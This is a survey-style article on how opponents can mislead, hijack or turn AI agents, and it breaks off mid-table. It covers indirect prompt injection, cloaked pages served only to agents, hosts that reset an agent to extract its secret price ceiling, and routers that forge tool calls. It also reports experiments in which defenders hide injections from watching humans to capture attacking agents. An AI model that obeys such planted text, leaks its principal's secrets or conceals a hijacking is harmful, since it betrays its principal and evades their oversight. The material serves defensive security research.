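# Risks when AI agents are deployed into systems controlled by adversaries

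## Agents, principals and environments run by an opponent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, reading the results and choosing its next action. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its mandate is the task the principal has set, including any limits and any facts the agent must keep private. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), an agent differs from a bare language model in that it keeps state from one turn to the next, makes plans, and changes its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents.

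Principals now deploy agents in environments that other parties control. An agent may negotiate on a seller's website, repair software on a machine its principal does not own, or explore a network whose owner does not want it to learn anything. It knows these environments only through text and images that an interested party may have written or chosen. That party may be able to mislead the agent, take it over or use it against the principal, and the principal may not notice.

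### The agent's loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program on the user's machine, the client, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the surroundings and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a request to use a tool or a final message to the user. If the model requests a tool, the client runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. One user request can take hundreds of rounds.

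The model retains nothing between rounds. Codex resends the whole history each time, so the transcript serves as the agent's working memory, and anyone who can edit the transcript can alter that memory. The agent's main output is usually the changes it made along the way, which the closing message only describes.

Suppose a clinic sends an agent to buy 200 office chairs. The clinic's reservation price (the most it would pay) is $180 a chair, and the agent must keep that figure secret. The agent reads listings, picks one, makes an offer, reads the reply and repeats the process. A seller who wants more than a fair price can try to influence the agent through anything it reads from outside, such as the listing, the reply, a tool's description or a note saved from an earlier visit. Unless the seller also controls the machine the agent runs on, they have no other way to influence it.

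### Content, platform and host

What an opponent can do to an agent depends on how much of its environment they control. Under content control, the opponent writes some of what the agent reads. Under platform control, the opponent is the agent's counterparty in a negotiation or transaction, or runs the service where it takes place. Under host control, the opponent runs the machine or service that the agent runs on or that its messages pass through.

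On a neutral marketplace, the chair seller has only content control. They can write a product description and perhaps plant a review. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), which tests agents on replicas of real websites, concentrates on text because attackers on real platforms typically control only the fields that users can edit, such as the location line of a calendar event in one of its scenarios. The seller could use such a field to make a false claim about the chairs, or to tell the agent to stop comparing prices and order at once. The latter is an indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent treats them as orders. Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, a position paper on agents in scientific computing, adds other places where instructions can be planted,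 including error logs, shared folders, tool descriptions and messages from another agent.

When the clinic's agent shops on the seller's own site, the seller can watch every search, decide what the agent sees next and adjust each offer to what the agent has just done. The seller can also show the agent a different page from the one people see. *AI Agent Traps*, a March 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes work by Zychlinski (2025) on sites that detect a visiting agent from its browser and behaviour, then serve it a page that looks identical to the public one but contains hidden instructions. A manager at the clinic who opened the same address to check would get the public page and find nothing wrong.

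An opponent who hosts the agent can remove most of its remaining protection. Suppose the seller offers to run the clinic's agent on the seller's own servers, for speed. Bolin explains that in Codex, the client determines which tools and instructions go to the model. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, the application also sets the label that identifies each message's source. Developers may even submit messages labelled as the assistant's that the model never produced. Neither document discusses a hostile host, but these ordinary features imply that a seller who controls the client could raise the clinic's ceiling from $180 to $240, delete a warning, or insert a promise to buy that the agent never made. The seller could read the clinic's reservation price directly from the prompt instead of having to coax it out of the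 agent. They could also copy the agent and rerun the negotiation until an approach worked.

Each degree of control includes the powers of the one before it. A platform or host could therefore do at least as much with an agent as an attacker who controls only its content. Li assumes that the attacker lacks administrator access and that the scheduler is trustworthy, but a principal whose agent runs on an opponent's hardware can assume neither.

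### Why a model takes an outsider's text for an order

Developers' main defense against injection is a principal hierarchy, a ranking of who may give the model orders. OpenAI puts its own rules first, then the application's developer, then the user. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless someone higher in the ranking grants it. If a web page contains an instruction to pay in advance, the purchasing agent should treat it only as information about the page. This ranking is a training target, and according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company's production models do not yet fully meet it.

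The ranking also has no level for a counterparty. OpenAI describes the user label as partly a catch-all for data that a developer wants to give the model. If a developer passes the seller's offers to the model under that label without marking them as untrusted, the seller gets the same rank as the clinic.

Even with correct labels, a language model has no reliable way to keep instructions separate from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares this problem with an older one, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers solved that by making the database treat form entries as data whatever they contained. A language model has no equivalent mechanism, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. In David C's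 example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter's request and the candidate's line reach the model as parts of the same text. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks the fault may never be fully fixed.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for this confusion inside the models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different source labels and trained a simple classifier (a probe) to read the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. When they ran it on an ordinary conversation about gardening, its results depended on the wording and hardly at all on the labels. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning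 when labelled correctly, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's.

This confusion affects behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. A separate test suggests that style is a cause. When the researchers rewrote attack text to keep its argument but remove its imitation of a trusted voice, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

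Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, approach the same weakness by proof. Suppose a detector must judge from a model's internal representation whether a piece of text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with each equally likely. The lowest error rate that any detector can reach is

P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of representations lie. It is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the best possible detector still errs once in a hundred cases, and an opponent can go looking for text that falls in the overlap.

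Overlap is certain for single words, because a model gives "send" the same starting vector whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers, where context and labels have altered the vectors, Pant and colleagues assume overlap rather than derive it, so that part of their argument depends on measurements like those of Ye and colleagues. Pant and colleagues add that a finite amount of training cannot certify a model's behaviour across the unlimited number of ways to encode one message. They conclude that no defence inside the shared stream can guarantee perfect protection, but they do not claim that all such defences are equally weak. They exempt designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately or that leave decisions about tool use to an outside program.

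Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) reported in *IH-Challenge* that training OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between higher- and lower-ranked instructions raised its average robustness over 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) shows that scores on conflicts between developer and user rose from 0.83 to 0.95, while those on conflicts between system and developer stayed at 0.86. The trained model also reached the top of an internal injection test, but that test used a fixed set of attacks. A seller who can try again after each failure is harder to resist, and Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human testers reached 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

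### What can happen to the agent

An opponent can mislead the agent without changing its task. The clinic's agent is still trying to buy chairs at a good price, but it relies on a false delivery date or an invented rival bidder. Even a perfect principal hierarchy would not prevent this, because it governs which instructions the agent follows, not whether a price list is true. The opponent may not even need to lie. Franklin and colleagues cite an experiment by Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) in which shopping agents that had first read distressing stories then chose less nutritious groceries.

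The agent can also give up private information, such as the $180 ceiling. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that another party tricks into misusing its legitimate access. Measured success rates vary widely with the setting. In studies that Franklin and colleagues collect, simple injections in banking tasks extracted personal data about 20% of the time, while injections presented as helpful guidance for the task succeeded more than 80% of the time against five web agents.

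An agent is hijacked when outside content causes it to act beyond its mandate. Li stresses that every step may be permitted. If the clinic's agent can open the payroll folder and a listing prompts it to do so, the access log will show an authorised account reading a file it is allowed to read. The agent has gone beyond its assigned task, but ordinary access controls have no record of that task. *AgentLSD* (2026), a test of AI security agents, similarly distinguishes traps that replace the agent's goal from traps that plant false evidence, which lead the agent to submit the wrong answer while pursuing the right goal.

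Finally, the agent may bring back harmful content that affects its later work. Chu describes an agent that retrieves a document in a routine search. The document corrupts the agent's long-term memory and has effects weeks later in an unrelated session, with nothing unusual visible at either time. In the clinic's case, the agent might save a note that the seller is a pre-approved supplier.

Franklin and colleagues sort attacks by the part of the agent's working cycle they target. Content injection traps target perception by hiding commands where software reads them but people don't look. Semantic manipulation traps target reasoning through slanted wording and framing. Cognitive state traps corrupt memory and learning, and behavioural control traps issue explicit commands, such as to send data out. Systemic traps set off many agents at once, as when a false signal sends them all after one scarce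 resource, and human-in-the-loop traps use the agent's output to manipulate the person supervising it. The paper is a taxonomy, and the success rates it quotes come from other people's studies, which tested different agents and defined success differently. The often-repeated 86%, for example, comes from the WASP benchmark and counts agents that an injection partly diverted; attackers achieved their full goal much less often. The evidence is also thinner for some categories. Franklin wrote on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* reports, but in the paper he and his colleagues call the systemic and human-in-the-loop categories more theoretical.

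### When an agent counts as turned

A turned agent still appears to serve its principal but serves an opponent's aims, knowingly or not. A hijacked agent is turned if it continues its original task or appears to. If the clinic's agent stops shopping and the clinic notices, the clinic has lost an agent, but nobody has turned it. A single leak is a similarly limited loss, but an agent that reveals the clinic's negotiating position in every round is working for the seller. A planted note turns the agent once the note begins to steer later purchases.

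It can be hard to say whether a misled agent still serves its principal. An agent that believes one false claim about a chair is still serving its principal, but has made a mistake. If the seller supplies nearly all of the agent's evidence, however, the agent's choices may serve the seller's interest throughout, and the agent is then loyal in little more than intention. The difference between these cases is a matter of degree, and an opponent who runs the platform or the host can bring about the second more easily than one who can only edit a listing.

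"Knowingly" should mean only that the agent's reasoning includes some recognition that it is now acting for someone else. Often there is no such recognition. If the model has mistaken the seller's sentence for the clinic's, obeying it seems to the model like obeying the clinic. If the seller has supplied false evidence, the agent may be reasoning soundly from false premises. In either case, the clinic could ask the agent whether it had stayed loyal and get a sincere but wrong answer. This differs from concealment, in which the agent's final reply contains no sign of a hijacking, whether or not its reasoning recognized one.

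## What a hostile host can do to an agent it runs

Researchers began to study host control in the 1990s, when they built mobile agents, which were programs that could pause on one machine, travel across a network with their data and resume on another. A program that needed to search a large database could go to the database instead of downloading it. But its owner had to let other people's machines run it, and some of those people might be competitors. The risk that a machine's owner would abuse the program became known as the malicious-host problem. Mobile agents contained no language models, but most of the analysis concerns who controls the machine, so it applies to today's agents too.

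### An agent among competitors

*Security for Mobile Agents* (Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, 1996) describes a customer who sends an agent to find a flight. The agent looks up and stores fares on United Airlines' server, does the same on American Airlines' server, and then books the better flight. American could raise the United fares in the agent's memory, or make the program skip to the step that books American. If American has the cheaper seats, United could change the number of seats the agent wants from 2 to 100 before the agent leaves its server. The agent would then fill American's flight with false bookings, and later customers would have to fly United. Farmer and colleagues concluded that an agent should make its critical decisions on a neutral machine, and that its sender should cryptographically seal anything that stays fixed during the trip.

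They also described how an intruder could turn an agent against its owner. A security team sends an agent to list the programs running on a suspect machine and bring back the list. The agent carries the addresses of both machines. An intruder who controls the suspect machine swaps the addresses, restarts the agent and sends it back. The agent then lists the programs on the security team's machine and delivers the list to the intruder. The intruder has changed only the agent's data, so a signature on its code would still be valid.

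Farmer and colleagues judged several protections impossible when a competitor owns the host. The sender cannot confirm that the host runs unmodified software, because the host could also tamper with any program sent to check. Test runs may find nothing, since a careful cheat would interfere only in rare but important cases. Checking the answer rarely works, because a sender who could predict it would not have needed to send the agent. An agent also cannot safely carry a usable key or credit card number on an untrusted host, because "someone will peek." They therefore expected the agent only to reserve a flight, leaving the customer to pay separately.

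Cryptography does help against hosts that the agent visits later. If United reports its fares truthfully and the agent encrypts them so that only the customer can read them, American cannot change them to its advantage. But the agent can no longer read the fares either, so it has to return to the customer before it can compare them.

### Reading, altering, replaying and lying

Jansen and Karygiannis (1999), in *Mobile Agent Security*, catalogued the threats a host poses to an agent for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A host can watch every instruction an agent executes, and so learn its negotiating strategy. It can alter the agent's code, data or messages, for example by changing "sell" to "buy". It can delay an order in a fast-moving market or stop the agent without notice. It can run a modified version of the software that produces wrong results. Anyone who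 captures an agent or its messages in transit can copy them, and can replay a purchase order so that the agent buys more than its owner intended. NIST withdrew the guide in 2018 because technology had become much more complex, but the catalogue still applies to an agent on someone else's server.

Besides reading the agent's price ceiling, a chair seller who hosts the clinic's agent could delete a rival's listing from the agent's notes, delay the agent until the rival's discount expires, or submit its order twice. The seller could also falsely tell the agent that the rival had run out of chairs.

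That last attack is the hardest to prevent. *A Framework to Protect Mobile Agents by Using Reference States* (Hohl, 2000) lists twelve areas of attack and finds that two would remain even if the host could neither read the agent's data nor tamper with the agent or its execution. The host could still refuse to run the agent, and it could still give false answers to the agent's requests for information. Hohl's approach compares the agent's final state with the state that an honest host would have produced from the same inputs. Execution traces and replication rely on similar comparisons. These comparisons can expose tampering, but not spying or false inputs.

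*Iago Attacks* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) shows that a malicious operating system can subvert a program just by lying to it, even when the program's memory is protected from the operating system. The program still has to request routine services, and the operating system can reply with carefully chosen numbers that lead the program to undermine its own security. A language-model agent depends on its host in the same way whenever it asks for a file, the time or the result of a command. The agent may be easier to mislead because it also accepts answers in ordinary prose.

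### Computing with encrypted functions

Sander and Tschudin (1998), in *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts*, proposed a way to stop the host from reading what it runs. Jansen and Karygiannis explain it with two people, Alex and Barb. Alex has a secret function f, Barb has an input x, and Alex wants to know f(x) without revealing f. Alex encrypts f as E(f) and sends Barb a program that computes E(f). Barb runs the program on x and returns the output, which Alex decrypts to get f(x).

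For example, the clinic might rank offers by a secret score:

score = 3 × price + 20 × delivery time in days

Some encryption schemes let anyone add two encrypted numbers, or multiply an encrypted number by an ordinary one, without decrypting anything. The agent can carry encrypted weights of 3 for price and 20 for delivery time. The seller's machine multiplies them by its price of $175 and delivery time of 10 days, adds the results, and gets an encrypted score of 725. Only the clinic can decrypt the weights and the score, so the seller learns neither.

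According to Hohl, the method could handle only polynomial and rational functions in 2000. Gentry (2009) removed this limit in principle in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices* by showing how to compute any function on encrypted data. The approach can also let the agent sign documents without the host learning the signing key. However, the host can then submit its own documents for signature unless the program restricts what it will sign.

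Encryption does not hide the agent's visible actions. *Cryptographic security for mobile code* points out that the method works only when the sender alone learns the result and the host learns nothing. If the host needs some of the output, the sender must place at least minimal trust in a third party. A buying agent must eventually tell the seller yes or no, and either answer reveals something about the most it will pay.

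The pattern of an agent's messages can reveal what it is doing, even to an observer who cannot read them. Jansen and Karygiannis describe a purchasing agent that sends three messages to a vendor, one to its home machine and then two more to the vendor. An observer could guess from this sequence that the agent had made a purchase. The clinic's agent would similarly reveal its interests through the pages it opens and the number of rivals it checks.

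### What the obfuscation theorem rules out

Another idea was to scramble the agent's code so thoroughly that the host would gain nothing useful by reading it. Hohl had proposed a temporary version, in which the agent expires before anyone can unscramble its code. By 2000, Hohl acknowledged that nobody knew whether strong enough scrambling existed or how to calculate a safe expiry date.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, settled the question for the strongest form of scrambling. An obfuscator O turns a program P into a new program O(P) that computes the same function and is not unreasonably longer or slower. Ideally, O(P) would be a virtual black box: having its code would be no more useful than being able to run P on inputs of one's choice. Formally, for every efficient attacker A that outputs a single bit, there must be an efficient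 simulator S such that, for every program P,

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S<sup>P</sup>(1<sup>|P|</sup>) = 1]| ≤ negl(|P|)

Here |P| is the length of the program. S<sup>P</sup> means that the simulator knows this length and can run P but cannot see its code. The function negl shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can satisfy this definition for all programs.

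Barak and colleagues' proof starts with two programs that contain the same two long random strings, α and β. Program C outputs β when given α, and zero when given anything else. Program D takes a program as input and outputs 1 only if that program turns α into β. Anyone who has the code for both can feed C's code into D and get a 1, however well the code is scrambled. Someone who can only run the programs would have to guess α, so they could not tell C from a program that always outputs zero. The code therefore reveals something that running the programs does not. Barak and colleagues then combined C and D into a single program with the same weakness.

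The theorem still allows some programs to be obfuscated. Under suitable cryptographic assumptions, for instance, a simple password checker can be scrambled so that it hides its password. The theorem also leaves open weaker kinds of obfuscation. Barak and colleagues suggested one, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires only that if two programs of equal size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. Garg, Gentry and colleagues published the first candidate construction for general programs in *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for All Circuits* (2013). Jain, Lin and Sahai based a construction on assumptions that cryptographers had already studied extensively in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2021).

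Indistinguishability obfuscation can hide keys inside suitably designed programs, but it is not guaranteed to hide the clinic's price ceiling. The guarantee covers only programs that compute the same function, and an agent that will pay up to $180 responds differently to an offer of $200 than one that will pay up to $240. Even a virtual black box would not protect the ceiling, because the seller can find it by running the agent.

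### Finding a reservation price by resetting the agent

Hohl and Rothermel's *A Protocol Preventing Blackbox Tests of Mobile Agents* (1999) described the general attack, in which a host runs the same agent several times with different inputs and observes what it does each time. Jansen and Karygiannis listed "experimental extraction" among the attacks that encrypted functions do not prevent.

Suppose the seller cannot read the clinic's instructions but knows that the ceiling is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000. The seller saves a copy of the agent just before the negotiation, makes the agent a final offer and notes whether it accepts. The seller then restores the copy, which has no memory of the offer, and tries another price. By choosing a price near the middle of the remaining range, the seller eliminates about half the possibilities each time.

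| Run | Final offer | Agent's reply | Possible ceilings |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 1 | $501 | Refuses | $1–$500 |
| 2 | $251 | Refuses | $1–$250 |
| 3 | $126 | Accepts | $126–$250 |
| 4 | $188 | Refuses | $126–$187 |
| 5 | $157 | Accepts | $157–$187 |
| 6 | $172 | Accepts | $172–$187 |
| 7 | $180 | Accepts | $180–$187 |
| 8 | $184 | Refuses | $180–$183 |
| 9 | $182 | Refuses | $180–$181 |
| 10 | $181 | Refuses | $180 |

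A search among N possible prices takes log₂ N runs, rounded up. Ten runs are enough for 1,000 prices because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Pricing in cents would raise the number of possibilities to 100,000 but require only 17 runs.

The seller then restores the agent one last time and offers $180. The clinic receives an order within its limit and the record of a short, unremarkable negotiation. If the seller would have accepted $140, the search has cost the clinic $8,000 on 200 chairs. Agents can also leak prices in ordinary bargaining, but resetting the agent lets the seller test offers without affecting the rest of the conversation.

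This example assumes that the agent accepts any final offer up to its ceiling. An agent that holds out for a better deal may refuse $180. The search then finds the highest price the agent will accept, which is at least as useful to the seller as the ceiling.

A language model's replies also vary by chance, because the software normally picks each token at random according to probabilities the model supplies. The same agent might accept $175 in one run and refuse it in the next. A host that controls this random choice can fix it and remove most of the variation. Otherwise, it can repeat each offer and take the majority reply. If each reply is independently wrong one time in five, the majority of 15 replies is wrong about 0.4% of the time. Ten steps of 15 runs each, or 150 runs, would find the exact price more than 95% of the time.

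Close to the ceiling, the agent's replies may be little better than chance. If they are wrong 45% of the time, a majority vote needs almost 700 runs to be as reliable. The number of runs grows with 1/(½ − e)², where e is the error rate. Randomness can therefore greatly increase the number of runs needed to find the exact ceiling, but a seller who only needs to be within a few dollars can stop much earlier.

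The host can also exploit randomness in the agent's responses by running it many times. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of mistakenly accepting $190, which is above its ceiling. In 300 runs, the seller has about a 95% chance of getting at least one acceptance. The seller can keep that run and discard the rest, leaving the clinic with a genuine message in which its own agent agreed to overpay.

Hohl and Rothermel's defence relies on registries, which are services on other machines that the sender trusts. An outside record is necessary because a reset erases the agent's memory of earlier offers.

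### When the model runs on another company's servers

In many agents, the model runs on a provider's servers, while the client program that calls it runs somewhere else. A hostile machine outside the provider's servers cannot inspect or change the model. What it can do depends largely on whether it runs the client.

| What the host can do | Whole agent on the host | Client, memory and tools on the host | Only saved memory and tools on the host |
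|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model | Yes | No | No |
| Read the mandate | Yes | Yes | Only what notes and tool requests reveal |
| Alter the agent's instructions | Yes | Yes | Only by planting text in notes or tool results |
| Reset the agent and try again | Yes | Yes, by resending an old transcript | No, unless the principal sends it again |
| Lie about results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delay or stop the work | Yes | Yes | Yes, for work that needs its tools |

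Running the model remotely does little to protect the principal if the client is on the hostile machine. A client like Codex resends the whole conversation in every round, so the host can reset the agent by sending an older version of the conversation, which is simpler than copying a running program. The client also needs credentials for the model provider, so the seller could run the price search at the clinic's expense. The provider might notice 150 nearly identical negotiations, but developers also repeat prompts for legitimate reasons.

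The clinic is better off if it runs the client on its own machine and the agent uses the seller's machine only for tools. The seller then no longer sees the full prompt and cannot rewind the conversation. Theorems about hiding code also matter less, because the seller has no agent code to study. But the agent still relies on the seller's machine for information, and the seller can read and edit any notes the agent saves there. The seller can also still carry out Hohl's two unpreventable attacks, refusing service and lying about results.

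### Measurements of malicious intermediaries

A hostile party can sit between a principal's machine and the model provider even if the principal trusts both. Many agents reach their models through a router, also called a relay, which offers models from several companies through one connection. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how the agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a separate one to the provider. The router can therefore read everything that passes through it, and the agent cannot tell a genuine reply from a substitute.

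A malicious router can, without prompt injection, write a tool request itself and present it as the model's, and the client may carry it out. Training the model to ignore outsiders' instructions does not help, because the forged request never passes through the model.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 routers. They bought access to 28 from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Nine routers, one paid and eight free, injected malicious code into replies. Two used triggers to evade detection. The researchers also sent decoy credentials that would alert them if touched. Seventeen routers touched the decoys for Amazon's cloud service, and one took cryptocurrency using a private key the researchers owned.

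About 2% of the routers in this sample injected code, but the sample was not random, so the figure can't be generalized to all routers. The number that did so is still worrying, because one router can serve many agents. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that people have downloaded one popular template for building routers 1.25 million times.

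An honest operator can also expose its customers. In one test, Liu and colleagues leaked an OpenAI key, which was then used to generate 100 million tokens of model output. In another, they set up weakly configured decoys, which received traffic that totaled 2 billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. They also counted 401 sessions already running in "YOLO mode", where the agent acts without asking for approval, so no person would check a forged command before it ran.

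Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, studied a smaller and more conventional group of 20 relays, chosen because they took ordinary payments and offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, nine matched it and one charged more. The researchers sent the same requests to the relays and to the official services, and repeated nearly all the tests 11 to 18 days later. To look for injected content, they asked for code and setup instructions, screened 3,332 replies for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses, and reviewed the flagged replies by hand, but confirmed no injections.

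This result is compatible with the earlier one. If 9 in every 428 relays injected code, a random sample of 20 would contain no such relay about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also sent harmless, self-contained requests, with no secrets to steal or running tools to hijack, so they could have missed a relay that attacks only under certain conditions.

Wu and colleagues did find that four relays returned tool calls in response to requests that had explicitly disabled tools. One relay returned 24 of the 30 calls, and the official services returned none. The calls were for a dummy tool and did not recur in the second round, and the researchers could not determine whether the relays had created them. Still, a client that automatically ran every tool call would have run these.

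Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. For one question, the official count was 36 tokens, while three relays reported about 4,400. Either hidden instructions added to the prompt or false accounting would explain the difference. One relay demonstrably charged for the extra tokens, but the researchers could not determine whether the others did.

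A host may also substitute a different model for the one the principal chose. Wu and colleagues asked relays factual and reasoning questions and compared their answers with official ones. In the first round, seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the other ten differed measurably for at least one model, although the gap between the price groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Either altered instructions or a cheaper substitute model could cause such differences. The test can also miss substitution, and flagged it only 4% of the time in simulations where the cheaper GPT-6 Luna supplied about a quarter of the answers in place of Astra. A principal that chose a model for its resistance to injection could therefore have some of its requests handled by a different one.

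These counts don't measure how much harm the relays cause. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* points out that Liu and colleagues' survey identified compromised routers but did not observe the agents that received the altered replies. Some clients would have blocked a forged command or asked a person to approve it, and others would have run it.

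## Experiments in which attacking agents were captured by their targets

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. AI agents now do some of this work, and criminals can use similar agents for real attacks. In both cases, the agent has to read the target system's replies, which the target's owner can control. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether the owner can use these replies to capture the agent, meaning to take control of it or of the machine it works from.

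Most of these researchers present capture as a defence against criminals. Their experiments are also the most direct test of whether an opponent can turn an agent against its principal, whether that principal is a criminal or a security company. The agent starts on the principal's machine, and the target's owner controls only the services it visits (platform control). If the owner can get the agent to open that machine to outsiders, the owner can control the machine too (host control).

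### The Mantis experiment

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduces Mantis, a program that a system's owner installs alongside the real services. The paper models an attack as a game between an attacking agent and a defender. The agent knows only the target's network address and has to break in and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The defender doesn't know which model drives the agent, what its goal is or which weakness it could exploit. The defender wins if the agent fails to retrieve the flag and the defender's planned sabotage succeeds. If the agent fails to retrieve the flag but avoids the sabotage, neither side wins.

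Mantis attracts agents with decoys, such as a file server that accepts anonymous visitors and a web page whose login form has a well-known flaw. Both resemble the practice exercises that models learn about hacking from, so agents tend to try them early.

A decoy sends ordinary replies until the agent exploits it, and Mantis adds an injection only then. Waiting helps confirm that the visitor is hostile, because an honest visitor would be unlikely to exploit the flaw. Pasquini and colleagues also found that agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress. Injections that seemed to continue the break-in worked better than the familiar order to ignore previous instructions. Formatting codes hide the injection from anyone watching the terminal or browser, but the agent reads the raw text. A principal who supervised the agent in the usual way could therefore miss its capture.

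One of the two aims a defender can choose is a "counterstrike", in which the attacking agent runs a command that gives the defender remote control of the machine the agent works from. The defender could then gather intelligence about the principal, seize the machine or use it to enter the principal's network. This is hacking back, which raises legal and ethical problems even in self-defence.

The milder aim is to stall the agent in a "tarpit", a fake file system in which every folder contains more folders with promising names. While the agent searches, it leaves the real services alone and its principal pays for every step. The defender can increase this cost by listing thousands of folders at a time, all of which the model has to read. With either aim, the agent mistakes the detour for progress on its mission, so the defender has redirected it as well as stopped it.

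Pasquini and colleagues tested three agent programs: PentestGPTAuto, AutoPenAgent and HackingBuddyGPT. All three ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the first two also ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three machines that the training site HackTheBox classes as "very easy". Each game lasted at most 30 rounds. The researchers played each combination ten times, for 450 games in the main comparison.

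Without Mantis, the agents captured the flag in 60% to 100% of games. With Mantis, they did so in fewer than 3%, and Mantis's sabotage succeeded in about 95%. A counterstrike took four to eight rounds on average. In further tests with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the success rate for each setup was between 80% and 100%.

The failures typically occurred because the agent mishandled its attack on the web decoy and moved on to another service without receiving the injection, rather than because it resisted the injection. No agent tried to leave the tarpit once inside, but it is unclear how long they would have stayed without the 30-round limit.

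Protecting the easy targets was a demanding test for Mantis, because the agent could find the real weakness about as quickly as the decoy. On two harder machines, the best agent failed in every trial even without Mantis. Mantis still diverted it every time, so an agent can endanger its principal even if it cannot complete its mission.

### Orders and false leads

A target can also capture an agent by planting a false claim that makes a harmful action look useful, without giving the agent an order. Heckel (2024), in *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, a Cambridge master's thesis completed shortly before the Mantis paper, compared this approach with direct orders. Heckel's decoy server placed a message in the line of text that a server sends to anyone who scans it. One version was an appeal to stop because the attack was wrong, another was an order to run a command, and the last was a false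 claim that the server had a known flaw and that a program for exploiting it was available elsewhere. That program would open the agent's own machine to the defender.

Heckel tried each message three times with each of three models, running simple agents on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 405B and Mistral Large 2. The appeal worked in one of nine trials, the command in all nine, and the false lead in six and a half, since Heckel gave one model a half score. Llama did best against the false lead because it often read the downloaded program first and then ran out of steps. These figures are rough, because a trap that works half the time would succeed in all three trials with a given model one time in eight. Heckel likens the agents to "script kiddies", unskilled hackers who readily run code from strangers.

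*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) extended the idea to 15 techniques, only one of which requires prompt injection. Cloaks hide valuable parts of a system or make them look worthless. Honey consists of decoys that reveal the presence of an agent. Traps stall the agent, confuse it or get it to run the defender's code. Most of the techniques exploit the fact that an agent can't break into an unfamiliar system without believing some of what it finds there.

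The researchers got all three penetration-testing agents they tested (PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal) to run untrusted code in their own terminals. The planted text merely gave the agents a reason to think the code would help. Techniques of this type worked 75% of the time against GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided the planted commands 44% of the time.

False leads could also waste an agent's time. In 20 trials, PentestGPT consistently followed a chain of 250 nested folders with enticing names to the end. In another test, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave it one obviously valuable task, logging in with verified credentials, then added worthless tasks to its list. After about 60 additions, it chose the login task, which was still on the list, only about 20% of the time.

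Wording the false claims as prompt injections helped in a few cases but generally made them less effective, often because the model recognised an attempt to manipulate it. So a model that has learned to distrust outsiders' orders may still act on their false information.

### What counted as success

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, studied the problem from the perspective of the agent's principal. They tested CAI, an open-source framework for security agents developed by Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics. Agents visited a malicious web server that returned a prompt injection in its reply. The researchers tried 14 variants, many of which disguised the harmful command in different ways, and ran each ten times. The injections succeeded in 128 of 140 attempts (91.4%), and compromise took about 20 seconds on average. The paper also reports a figure of 100%, the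 share of variants that worked at least once.

One variant made the agent send its machine's settings to the server, including a secret key for a paid service. In the paper's detailed example of a takeover, however, the researchers counted the attack as a success when the agent was about to give up control of its machine, and they stopped the agent just before it ran the final command.

The high percentages in these four works measure different events.

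| Experiment | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | Agent missed the flag and either gave up control of its machine or stayed in the tarpit | About 95% of games |
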